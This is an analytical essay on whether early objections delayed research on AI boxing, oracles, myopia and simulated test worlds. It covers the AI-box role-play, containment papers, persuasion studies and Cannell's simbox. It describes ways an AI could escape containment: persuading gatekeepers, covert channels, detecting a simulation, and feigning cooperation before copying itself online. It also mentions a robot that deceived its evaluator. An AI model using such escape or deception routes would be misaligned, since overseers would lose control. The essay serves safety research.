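# Did early dismissals delay research on AI boxing, oracles and myopia?

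## The dismissals, the charge of delay and how to test it

AI boxing, oracle AI, tool AI and myopia are four proposals for making a very capable artificial intelligence safer by limiting what it can do or how far ahead it looks. Alignment tries to give an AI goals that agree with human ones, whereas supporters of these proposals hope for some protection even if the goals turn out wrong. People have argued about such proposals since about 2002, largely on internet forums and in the papers of small research institutes. The argument was mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and critics often replied that such a system would find a way around the restriction. Some people now think that this reply delayed useful experiments by years. Others think that it kept scarce researchers from wasting their time, or that it made no difference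 because there was nothing yet to experiment on.

### Four restrictions and one objection

Boxing, also called containment, means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. An everyday example is opening a suspicious program on a computer with no network connection. Contributors to LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place, describe a boxed AI as one that has limited communication with a human liaison and no other contact with the world.

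An oracle AI only answers questions. The idea overlaps with boxing, and the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, lists building an oracle as one way to keep an AI in its box.

A tool AI gives a person information or plans but does not act on them itself. A route planner, for example, shows several routes to the airport, and the driver picks one. A self-driving taxi would be an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal.

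Myopia means optimising only for the present step or episode, ignoring later reward. A clerk hired for one afternoon is in roughly this position, since he gains nothing by arranging the files so that the office cannot manage without him next month. Contributors to LessWrong describe a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query and does not try to influence what happens afterwards.

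The circumvention dismissal is the rejection of a safety measure because a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way round it. Its general form has four steps:

1. A useful AI needs some channel to the world, if only the text of its answers.
2. Designers can block only those misuses of the channel that occur to them.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI whose goals conflict with theirs will look for the remaining misuses, and will look more cleverly than they did.
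4. The measure therefore fails against such an AI.

For boxing, the argument is usually that a superintelligence might persuade the liaison to open the box. The LessWrong entry also mentions a more speculative route, the discovery of unknown physics. For oracles, the argument starts from the fact that an answer is itself an action on the world. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* page, a sufficiently intelligent system could have a deep impact through its input and output alone. With a tool AI, the person who follows the plan does the acting. The argument fits myopia less well, because a truly short-sighted AI has no motive to plan an escape that would benefit it only later. The objection to myopia has to be that a capable system will not stay short-sighted.

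People often add an unstated fifth step, that research on the measure is a waste of time, but this does not follow from the other four. The same LessWrong contributors who think it unlikely that anyone could box an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) in the long term also allow that attempts may add some safety during development. The dispute about delay is over how many people took the fifth step and whether they acted on it.

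### The charge, from memory

The delay claim is that useful, testable research started later than it would have because critics dismissed boxing, oracles and myopia as measures an AI could circumvent. People have made this claim mostly in forum comments, recalling events from ten or more years earlier.

One such comment dates from about September 2022, in *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a LessWrong thread for beginners. A newcomer had asked why everybody had given up on containment. The newcomer granted that a superintelligence would almost certainly get out, but compared it to the chess program Stockfish, saying that Stockfish would win every game without its queen but would usually lose without its queen and rooks. A big enough handicap might at least make the AI's attempt to escape visible, and so serve as a fire alarm.

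The commenter who answered warned that the history was "all from memory" and that they had not been closely involved. In this account, people debated boxing ten or fifteen years earlier, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that nobody could contain an AGI. To support this, he played a boxed AI in a role-playing game and talked his opponents into releasing him. After that "the community mostly stopped talking about boxing", and AI companies were "under no community pressure to do any kind of containment". OpenAI had tested a model with web access, and other groups had given models a command line. The commenter thought that if the community had supported boxing, it would have pressed the companies to stop such work or at least publish their precautions.

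A second version appeared in spring 2023, just after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. In *Is law (AI lawyer) safety critical?*, a page of collected forum comments, Lone Pine told the history as a mock dialogue. Yudkowsky warns of disaster, technological optimists propose a box, and Yudkowsky explains, correctly in Lone Pine's view, why the box will fail. Twenty years later the optimists reply, "Oh okay, AI boxing won't work. Let's not bother." Lone Pine then asked whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed Microsoft's New Bing and the ChatGPT plugins by a year or two, and answered, "We cannot know."

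Lone Pine's comment appeared under Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023) and drew several others. One commenter called the neglect of boxing the alignment community's largest failure so far, but conceded that the companies would probably have resisted boxing anyway. Another blamed Yudkowsky for a standard of perfection by which any security measure with a visible flaw was worthless.

A third commenter in that discussion reported having proposed, the year before, to train a general AI on data purged of all reference to humans and computers and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where alignment researchers could study it. Acquaintances who worried about AI safety answered that the plan might gain a little time but would not work for the most superhuman systems, which would recognize the simulation and break out. The commenter asked whether studying the AI could speed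 up alignment research, but the acquaintances thought it risky and advised against trying. By the commenter's account, they had come to find the idea reasonable a few months later.

This is the only recollection in which a circumvention dismissal discouraged a particular piece of research, and it is modest evidence of delay. The advisers changed their minds within months. The proposal also called for training a general AI from scratch on censored data, which few people outside a large laboratory could have attempted even with encouragement.

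The charge was still being made after RAND, an American think tank, published a report in 2025 on safeguards against a superintelligent agent. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, suggested that Yudkowsky's game may have helped persuade the young field that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end. The commentator thought it wrong to dismiss containment on that ground, but also thought most of the safeguards in RAND's report were too weak. The commentator offered no evidence that the game had changed anyone's plans.

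Most of these people were complaining about something other than research. Lone Pine was talking about product launches when describing a lost year or two, and the 2022 commenter regretted the lack of public pressure on companies. Either loss could have slowed experiments indirectly, if companies under pressure had paid for work on containment, but nobody in the threads gave an example of an experiment lost this way.

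Another participant in the 2022 thread replied that this history was inaccurate. The participant said people broadly agreed that boxing could not hold an AI for long while capabilities kept growing, but had never agreed that it was pointless. In the participant's account, many questions remained open about whether to do it anyway, in the hope of gaining a few months or perhaps years. The participant favoured keeping AIs off the internet and pointed to a recent argument about WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model. Several forum members in that argument did urge OpenAI to box its systems and accept the inconvenience. Lone Pine's complaint that nobody had ever said "this needs to happen" is therefore too strong, at least for 2022.

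The reply is also a recollection, and the first commenter had already misremembered one detail, saying that Yudkowsky played two games when the LessWrong entry gives the number as five. The reply also doesn't fully answer the charge, because a person can think boxing is worth doing and never write a paper about it. Finding out whether anybody was working on boxing requires looking at the papers and their dates.

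### Steering, or a lack of anything to test

The steering claim is that the dismissals did move effort away from restrictions, and rightly, because harder and more important problems needed the people. The argument for oracles, as given in the Alignment Forum entry, is that an oracle intelligent enough to change the world through its answers is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals, so building a safe one requires a full specification of human values. Anyone who had such a specification could build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI with goals that are good for humanity, and would not need the oracle.

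If every premise holds, work on oracles is a detour back to the original problem. The premise about safety is the most open to doubt. A full specification of human values may be necessary if "safe" means safe at any level of intelligence, but an oracle of modest ability might need much less, and work on it would then differ from work on Friendly AI.

Whether modest systems deserve attention depends on how long they will be around. The commenter who recalled the boxing debate said Yudkowsky believed in a very fast take-off from weak AGI to superintelligence, which would leave people little experience with weak AGIs before disaster. A box that holds only weak systems would then be useful for a very short time, but if the take-off lasts years, it would be useful throughout the period when people could learn most from the systems inside it. Language models have been useful for more than six years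 without being superintelligent, which is long enough for many experiments. This was much harder to know in 2008, and people can still only guess how long the last stretch before superintelligence will be.

Lone Pine described the same choice from the other side, saying that people who shared Yudkowsky's position wanted a purely software solution. They took no interest in strengthening society's defences because they expected the AI to be clever enough to kill with a butter knife. Lone Pine was discussing bans on dangerous technologies, but the point also applies to boxes. Lone Pine suspected that the real disagreement was over which path was promising and how much collective effort remained. A supporter of steering could accept that description, and would point first to MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal agent reasons and keeps its goals.

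According to the missing-models explanation, the experiments had to wait for systems capable enough to be worth testing, so a warmer reception for boxing in 2005 or 2010 would have produced little besides more essays. If that is right, the quarrel between the two parties matters less. Participants in *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* were still making a similar point in 2022. One told a newcomer a story about an AI that feigns cooperation until it reaches the internet and copies itself, then called the story largely theoretical because no existing system could plan far enough ahead or model humans well enough. Another knew of no system that could plan over days or weeks in the real world.

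The teller of that story added an example that cuts the other way. An AI learning to grasp a ball in a simulation, from human feedback, had instead learned to move its hand in front of the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had hold of the ball. It had no notion of deceiving anyone. A very limited system had nonetheless produced a failure worth studying, and researchers had not needed to wait for one that could plot an escape. How long they had to wait thus depends on the experiment. Three kinds of test system became available at roughly these dates:

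- 2013 to 2016, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward signal. DeepMind published a network that learned Atari games in December 2013, and its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Such systems allow tests of myopia and of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want.
- 2019 to 2020, capable language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in mid-2020. Researchers could now put questions to a general-purpose system in ordinary language and examine the effect of its answers on readers.
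- 2021 to 2023, tool-using agents. Facebook AI Research gave a language model access to a search engine in mid-2021, OpenAI presented WebGPT that December, and the ChatGPT plugins followed in March 2023. OpenAI confined the plugins' browser to GET requests, which fetch a page and are supposed to change nothing on the site. The author of *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* wondered how long that limit would last.

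Only the tool-using systems had much need of a literal box, since a model that just returns text has no network access to remove. For other purposes, the list may make the missing-models explanation look stronger than it is. Reinforcement learning in tiny worlds, with a table of values instead of a neural network, goes back to the 1980s, and a proof about an idealised oracle needs no working system.

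### Five questions for each case

The general arguments do not show which explanation is right, and the right explanation may differ between oracles and boxes. Each of the eight cases that follow is therefore examined using the same questions.

1. Did critics reject the idea on circumvention grounds, and how flatly? "This will fail against a superintelligence" is a much weaker verdict than "do not bother".
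2. Did anyone able to do the work refrain because of that? A harsh forum comment delays nothing if the people with the skill and the money never read it, or read it and carried on. Lack of interest, lack of funds and commercial pressure produce the same silence.
3. Could someone have run the tests earlier? The dates above set a limit for experiments on trained models, and simpler methods sometimes move it back.
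4. Does the later work answer the question that critics dismissed, or one about weaker systems?
5. What did people do instead, and was it worth more?

The delay claim holds in a given case only if critics rejected the idea because they expected it to be circumvented, someone capable of doing the research held back for that reason, and a useful test was feasible at the time. Where no such test was feasible, the lack of models is enough to explain why the research didn't happen sooner. The steering claim can hold even if a delay is proven, as long as the work done in the meantime was worth more than the work postponed. That comparison is the least certain part of the assessment, because nobody can observe what the postponed research would have found.

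Boxing experiments on weaker systems can support the early dismissals more easily than they can refute them. Suppose that researchers box a present-day language model, instruct it to escape, and watch it fail a thousand times. This gives very little evidence about a stronger system, and it doesn't count against the critics, who were talking about an AI that outthinks its keepers. If the model does escape, a stronger one presumably could too, which supports the dismissal. Experiments can bear on superintelligence indirectly, by measuring how often the box fails as the gap in ability between the AI and its keepers widens, but researchers still have to extrapolate from the last measured point to a system that nobody has built.

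The dismissals could have delayed useful research even if the critics were right about superintelligence. If a box holds the systems that people use over a decade, research on boxes is useful during that decade, even if every box eventually fails. Lone Pine agreed with Yudkowsky that boxing would not work, but regretted that nobody had pushed for it.

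## Boxing after the AI-box experiment, 2002 to 2016

The AI-box experiment, a role-playing game that some people blame for the neglect of boxing, began as a bet about persuasion. In 2002, Yudkowsky presented the disagreement as a dialogue on a web page. One speaker proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single communication line to its programmers. The other says this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, one well beyond human ability, would persuade someone to let it out. The first speaker can't imagine any words having that effect and insists that a person can always say no, so the second offers ten dollars to try it.

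### Rules, stakes and secrecy

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept the AI in. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

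Those first games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game. Under it, the AI player may lie, and may invent the result of any test the gatekeeper proposes, but may not offer anything of real value or win by a trick of wording. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason, and may drop out of character to resist. No one else may help. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both consent.

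Yudkowsky kept the conversation secret because he expected onlookers who read it to say that it would never have worked on them. The secrecy suited his purpose, which was to shake people's confidence that no conversation could persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out. But it also kept box designers from learning which arguments worked, on what sort of person, and whether a warning or a second gatekeeper would have helped.

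The web page covers only the two games of 2002, which may be why some people remember only two. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, reports three more. After the first games, people began offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He checked that they could afford the loss before playing. He won the first of these three games, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started losing.

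### Three wins in five

If the games were independent trials with one fixed chance of success, three wins in five would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 15% to 95%. A persuader with a 15% chance would win three or more games only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would win three or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore compatible with a persuader who usually fails and with one who almost always succeeds.

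The games also differed in their opponents and stakes, so they were not independent trials of the same thing. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. A commenter in *AI in a box*, a discussion on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, objected that this selected people who were at least sympathetic to his way of thinking. Yudkowsky thought the later opponents were curious rather than convinced, and they had far more money at stake. He won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes ones. This is consistent with money strengthening a gatekeeper's resolve, but it could easily have happened by chance.

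Other players repeated the game with mixed results. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached, and won many but not all of them. A player called Tuxedage reported two wins and three losses in 2013. He lost the last two of these games to challengers he had picked because they bid the most, and one of the two lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

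If the players reported honestly, Yudkowsky's three wins refute the claim that no conversation could ever make a determined person open the box. The small sample gives little evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give way, and none about boxes with several gatekeepers. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One of the gatekeepers who released him later said that he still advocated boxing where it made sense, and that the games did not show it to be useless.

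A critic of boxing can reply that even a low success rate is alarming. If an AI has a 1% chance of succeeding at each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defender can answer that operators have some control over the number of attempts. They can keep records, shut the system down after the first suspicious conversation, or give it a good enough alternative that it has little reason to try an unlikely escape. Which of them is right depends on rates that nobody had measured and that could not be estimated from five secret games.

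People could have measured some of those rates without any AI. Yudkowsky's page lists variants that he had no time to run, including a committee of gatekeepers, a gatekeeper who is physically able to release the AI but not entitled to, and a judge who decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a disguised means of escape. Hal Finney, an early reader, suggested questioning the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was. A hundred games at $20 each would have cost $2,000, taken several hundred hours of volunteers' time, and narrowed the interval to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate. Because the persuaders would have been human, the result would have been a lower bound on what a more capable AI could do.

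### "That Alien Message"

In May 2008 Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message", a short story about what an AI might work out, whereas the AI-box game had concerned what it might say. It is set on an Earth where people are much cleverer on average than in reality. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, which scientists find encodes a few pictures from somewhere else. The pictures arrive years apart, and the scientists use the gaps to extract everything they can from each one. They discover that their universe is a simulation and that the beings running it think far more slowly than they do, and eventually they understand how the outside world works. By the time those beings notice anything, the people inside the simulation have the upper hand.

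The reader is meant to identify with the prisoners and then see that humans would be the slow beings outside. Yudkowsky drew two lessons. The first is that a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than its keepers has centuries to plan between one of their messages and the next. The second is that an ideal reasoner would learn much more from a few frames of video than people do, who think of them as almost no information because they do so little with them. He argued that such a reasoner would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis after three frames of a falling apple.

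This extends the circumvention dismissal to a defence that the game did not test. A designer who accepts that conversation is dangerous might try to keep the AI too ignorant about people to manipulate them. If Yudkowsky is right, this defence fails too, because any useful task reveals some information about the world it comes from.

The story's argument is weakest on the quantity of information. A message of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, however clever the recipient is. Yudkowsky conceded that three frames of an apple may bring general relativity into consideration without giving much reason to prefer it to Newton's theory. The viewer can learn still less from them about the particular person holding the camera. A story can illustrate one answer to how far a clever system can get on limited data, but testing that answer takes experiments, and in 2008 no learning system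 was general enough for them.

The same year, Yudkowsky moved closer to telling people not to work on boxing. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he listed proposals for boxing an AI among the "clever shortcuts" that people kept bringing him. He wrote that describing the flaw in each would take a long time, and that readers should be very suspicious of anyone who offered a solution needing only ordinary effort. Unlike the 2002 dialogue, this advice made no exception for less capable systems.

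### Confinement in print

Computer scientists had studied a version of the problem since Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data and wants to be sure it reports nothing to its owner. He identified three ways the program might leak data: through stored data that others can read, through legitimate outputs such as the bill, and through covert channels, which are features of the system that nobody intended for communication. He proposed that a confined program should call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined, and that the customer should be able to determine what passes through the remaining channels.

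By 1985 the US Department of Defense required developers of its more secure classes of computer system to search for covert channels and to measure or estimate how many bits a second each could carry. Its guidance treated channels carrying less than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. That limit is sensible for protecting a large file, but over a two-hour conversation it still lets through about 7,200 bits, or 900 characters of plain text. If a paragraph can persuade someone, a low rate of leakage doesn't guarantee safety. Lampson's customer also had an advantage over an AI's gatekeeper, because the program wasn't trying to change the customer's mind.

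The philosopher David Chalmers brought confinement into academic discussion of superintelligence with *The Singularity* (2010). He considered creating AIs inside a "leakproof" simulated world, with no information passing in or out. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because an AI that affects no one is useless, and even observing it lets information out. He still recommended starting AIs in a simulated world, so that people could learn something about their character before deciding whether to release them. Chalmers described no experiment, and nobody could have carried out his proposal with the systems of 2010.

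That December, Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, made a more technical proposal in a LessWrong post, "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI". He suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, so that only a small, chosen output ever becomes readable. Craig Gentry had published the first complete scheme for such encryption the year before, and it was far too slow for any serious program. Thirteen years passed before a LessWrong contributor, Lysandre Terrisse, announced a plan to build such a box. In May 2024 Terrisse reported having disproved one encryption scheme and partly repaired it. Someone could have done that cryptographic work sooner, but the method would still have been too slow to run any useful AI.

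Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replied to Chalmers with *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He adapted Lampson's problem to AI, defining it as keeping an intelligent system in an environment from which it can exchange no unauthorised information, by legitimate or covert channels. His protocol graded types of communication by how much information they let through, from free conversation down to a choice among fixed answers. It also favoured "safe questions", which humans could answer unaided, given enough time. Yampolskiy claimed only that such a protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system. The grading suggests an obvious experiment in narrowing the channel step by step to see how much influence remains. He did not run it, and no machine persuasive enough for it existed.

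A longer paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also appeared in 2012. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the whole range of proposals and put confinement and oracles among the more promising for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred teaching an AI human values or modelling its design on the human mind.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed a different use for the box, as a place to test an AGI. They expected careful developers to run such tests before using the system, but warned that the tests might be dangerous, or worthless, if the AGI could tamper with the test environment. A container would have to keep the results trustworthy as well as keep the system in. They listed the requirements for such a container, the existing software that might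 meet them and the weaknesses that remained. Most of this was testable in 2016, since security engineers already attacked ordinary sandboxes as part of their work. The paper was a survey with no experiments of its own, and AI laboratories took up the practical work in the 2020s.

The series of papers fits poorly with the recollection that people mostly stopped talking about boxing. LessWrong lists 19 posts on the subject from 2008 to 2015, though none from 2016. The list is a rough guide, since readers tag the posts and may do so years later. Judging by their titles, nine of the 19 are about the role-playing game, whose best-known player would not disclose his method. Forum members kept discussing boxing, but much of that discussion was about how to win the game.

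### The standard reply and the private worry

Kaj Sotala's view is better evidence than the recollections of 2022 and 2023, because he had surveyed the field and wrote earlier. In January 2018 he commented on Pace (2018), *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post that recommended technical over political solutions. Sotala argued that technical work on oracles could be wasted for a social reason, since even an AI that wants to stay in its box is little help if other people have reasons to let theirs out.

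Another commenter replied that everyone who had contributed usefully to work on oracles already knew this. According to the commenter, these people all recognised that the world would end if several organisations held an oracle for any length of time, and were really asking whether the sole owner of one could save the world in about six months.

Sotala had looked for this view in print but found no mention of it in Chalmers, Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, or Babcock and his co-authors, all of whom discussed only whether containment was feasible. He said that in informal discussion, the standard response to a newcomer who suggested boxing had always been "you can't box an AI that's smarter than you", sometimes with a reference to Yudkowsky's games. People would then digress into whether intelligence is magic and how far to trust the games.

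The other commenter did not dispute this, but said that nobody could have put the real worry into a serious journal article in the 2010s, because it sounded too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe". Readers would have had to look for it in blogs and private correspondence. Sotala accepted that the researchers might well think this way, but was all the more frustrated that the public still heard the weaker argument.

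The exchange supports half of the delay claim. Sotala, a specialist, confirms that newcomers routinely met the circumvention dismissal, but does not complain about lost experiments. If the other commenter is right, the researchers who could have done the work had a different reason to think boxing was not enough, one that would have applied even to a perfect box. Nobody can check a private belief that its holders avoided publishing, but Sotala had been making a similar argument in public. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) argued that catastrophe could come by several routes, so preventing escape would block only one. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) listed reasons why owners might release an AI deliberately, including profit, competition, crime and moral conviction.

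### Measuring whether a machine can persuade

Researchers couldn't run experiments on the persuasion premise until they had language models, and political scientists did much of the work. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a large study that the institute carried out with university researchers. They tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people and over 700 political issues.

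Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They could prepare beforehand, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

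Across the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion 13.9 points more than a neutral conversation did. The debaters moved opinion 6.0 points less than the AI did. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In the third experiment, canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI did.

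The most useful result for anyone designing a box came from making the AI slower and its messages shorter. It normally replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words and delayed its replies by a minute and a half, close to the debaters' own pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and this number predicted persuasion very closely across all the groups. Accuracy mattered much less, and people were poor at noticing false claims. This comes close to the experiment that Yampolskiy's grading suggested, and narrowing the channel did reduce the AI's influence. Most of the effect remained, though, so a gatekeeper would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater.

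In the fourth experiment, participants made a real but low-stakes decision about whether to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. Such slow fading does little to protect a gatekeeper, because one mistake is enough to release the AI, but it is a reason to bar anyone from acting on a request until some weeks after the conversation. The 2002 protocol let the AI player skip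 such a delay.

Hackenburg and colleagues also narrowed their conclusion. In the June version, which Clark (2026) quoted in *Import AI 462*, they described the AI as a better conversational persuader than the most expert humans they could recruit. In the revised version, they limited the claim to text and to the humans they tested.

None of this measures how often a gatekeeper would open a box. The participants were strangers with no duty to resist, and a shift of 14 points on a policy question is much less than abandoning a firm commitment. A gatekeeper would know that the speaker was an AI and might be hostile. With today's models, researchers could cheaply run a closer test by paying people to hold out, assigning each of them at random to a human or an AI persuader, and publishing the release rates.

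### What the case says on the five questions

Critics rejected boxing because they thought an AI could get around it. Yudkowsky's first version of this argument applied only to an AI beyond human ability, but others, and Yudkowsky himself in 2008, came close to telling newcomers to drop the subject.

There is much less evidence that anyone able to do the work held back. Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Babcock and Kramár all wrote about confinement despite the dismissal, and none of them ran an experiment. Something other than discouragement must have stopped them, most likely the lack of a system worth confining. The best argument for the delay claim is that these were very few people, and a friendlier reception might have attracted others more interested in experiments. That is possible, but no such person has come forward.

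Some tests could have come earlier. Engineers had been measuring covert channels for decades, and anyone could have run a large, open version of the gatekeeper game from 2002, though nobody could have measured an AI's persuasiveness before about 2020. The lack of a large gatekeeper experiment is the clearest loss in this case. The dismissal is part of the reason nobody ran one, since people who thought the matter settled had no reason to collect more data. Yudkowsky's secrecy probably mattered more, because it led later players to treat the game as a feat of skill.

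Later persuasion research concerns systems weaker than a superintelligence, but on balance it favours the critics' premise, because these systems already out-argue champion debaters by text. The research also measured a benefit from restricting the channel, which is evidence that defenders of boxing lacked in the earlier argument.

The main alternative to boxing research at MIRI was mathematical work, whose value has to be judged on its own results. It would not have to achieve much to be worth more than the boxing research it replaced, because the only boxing experiment that people demonstrably could have run and did not would have cost a few thousand dollars and provided evidence about human persuaders.

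## Simulated worlds as a place to test AI, 2010 to 2026

In the AI-box game, the AI knows that it is in a box and that a person can open it. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong contributor, proposed withholding that knowledge by raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would believe they were human and have no reason to doubt it. They would not try to escape because they would not know that anything existed outside their world.

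### From simulated researchers to a test of character

In the 2010 version, operators put information into the world only once, when they build it, and afterwards only take information out. They can pause and rewind events and read the inhabitants' thoughts as searchable text. The inhabitants work on technologies such as uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Eventually the operators "promote" the most ethical inhabitants and reveal the truth.

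Useful research made it harder to hide the simulation from its inhabitants, because one who studied computing might invent simulations and begin to wonder whether they lived in one. Cannell suggested making the simulated world's computers weaker and its brains apparently more powerful, so that AI would seem a distant prospect. He conceded that too much of this would make the inhabitants less useful.

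Twelve years later, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he wanted the world mainly as a test. "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", his proposed way of making an AI care about others. The test runs roughly as follows:

1. Operators withhold modern knowledge. The agents live and die in a low-technology world, perhaps a fantasy world with magic. They have no words for "computer" or "simulation", and their senses develop to fit the world's own graphics.
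2. The agents have to cooperate and compete to survive. Operators observe how capable each one is and score its altruism, meaning how far it helps others get what they want or increases their power to do so. Ideally an agent gains enough power to save its world or destroy it.
3. Operators repeat this with many designs in worlds of varying complexity, and look for trends that predict how a larger version would behave outside.
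4. What leaves the simbox depends on the risk. A dangerous agent might yield only its score, while a trusted one could leave with its memories and help to design better AIs.

Cannell thought that the simplest useful simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and that later ones might resemble the video game Minecraft.

Cannell worried less about hacking than about religion. An agent that expects a god to judge it has a selfish reason to behave well, so its behaviour reveals little about its character. He therefore wanted worlds with no belief in divine judgement, or with a god who judges by arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness. In 2010 he had considered using a fake god, with a heaven and a hell, to motivate the inhabitants, but by 2022 he thought such a belief would ruin the test. The belief is a religious form of what researchers now call evaluation awareness, a model's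 recognition that it is being tested.

### The objections and Cannell's replies

Commenters on the 2010 post objected almost at once that an AI would get around the sandbox. One grouped Cannell's idea with "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI", and compared the operators to ten-year-olds trying to dupe a brilliant adult. Another liked the sandbox as an extra safeguard but assumed that the AI would talk its creators into releasing it. Cannell answered that an AI was unlikely to lobby creators it did not believe existed. He also said his proposal differed from "That Alien Message", in which the people outside reveal themselves by sending messages.

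The first commenter then objected more specifically that a world that looks undesigned has to grow from very simple rules, and that nobody would have enough computing power to run one from its beginning up to a civilisation. If the operators took shortcuts, the inhabitants could find traces of them. The commenter was confident of not living in a simulation written by anyone less intelligent. Cannell replied that the operators could start the simulation only a few generations back, and that minds raised among the shortcuts would accept them as the way the world is.

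In 2022 Cannell added an argument from education. If someone raised the great mathematician John von Neumann in a village around 400 BCE, he argued, the best result might be another Plato, and Plato came nowhere near breaking out of a simulation. Cannell granted that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime. But he thought this would take computation on the scale of a whole civilisation, which the operators would notice, and that the first human-level AIs would have far less. He thus gave up the claim his critics were attacking, that the box would hold a superintelligence, and kept the narrower claim that it could hold the first human-level AIs.

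A second criticism was that the withheld knowledge is what makes an AI useful. A commenter in 2010 pointed out that a cure for cancer found in a world unlike ours would probably not work here. The 2022 proposal avoids this problem because it produces a tested AI design, which operators can later train on real knowledge. If finding a good design takes N training runs in simboxes, training it on real knowledge brings the total to N + 1. Cannell estimated that this extra run would take 10²⁵ operations (10¹⁶ a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years of experience) and cost under $10 million at the prices of the time.

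A critic replied that generating the agents' experience would be the expensive part. Developers train language models cheaply because people have already written the text on the internet, whereas a simbox has to generate everything its agents learn from. Cannell told the critic to forget language models and think of agents that learn by playing games, as DeepMind's did. The industry's leading systems have instead learned largely from human text, including text about computers, simulations and AI tests.

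Cannell's weakest answer was to the objection that good behaviour inside a simulation need not carry over to the real world. One critic, who strongly favoured sandbox tests, feared that the same starting code might grow into a well-behaved AI in the sandbox and a dangerous one with access to the real world. Cannell agreed that passing the test could not guarantee safety, but expected a wide enough range of simulated worlds to cover the situations an AI would meet later. However, no low-technology world can cover the point at which the AI leaves the simulation and gains modern knowledge and perhaps far more computing power.

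### Gridworlds

Researchers had by then built much smaller worlds for testing safety. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind presented environments in which an agent moves around a board of squares. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a performance score hidden from it records whether it does what the designers wanted. The environments test, among other things, whether an agent lets people switch it off, avoids needless damage, explores without destroying itself, and copes when conditions change after training.

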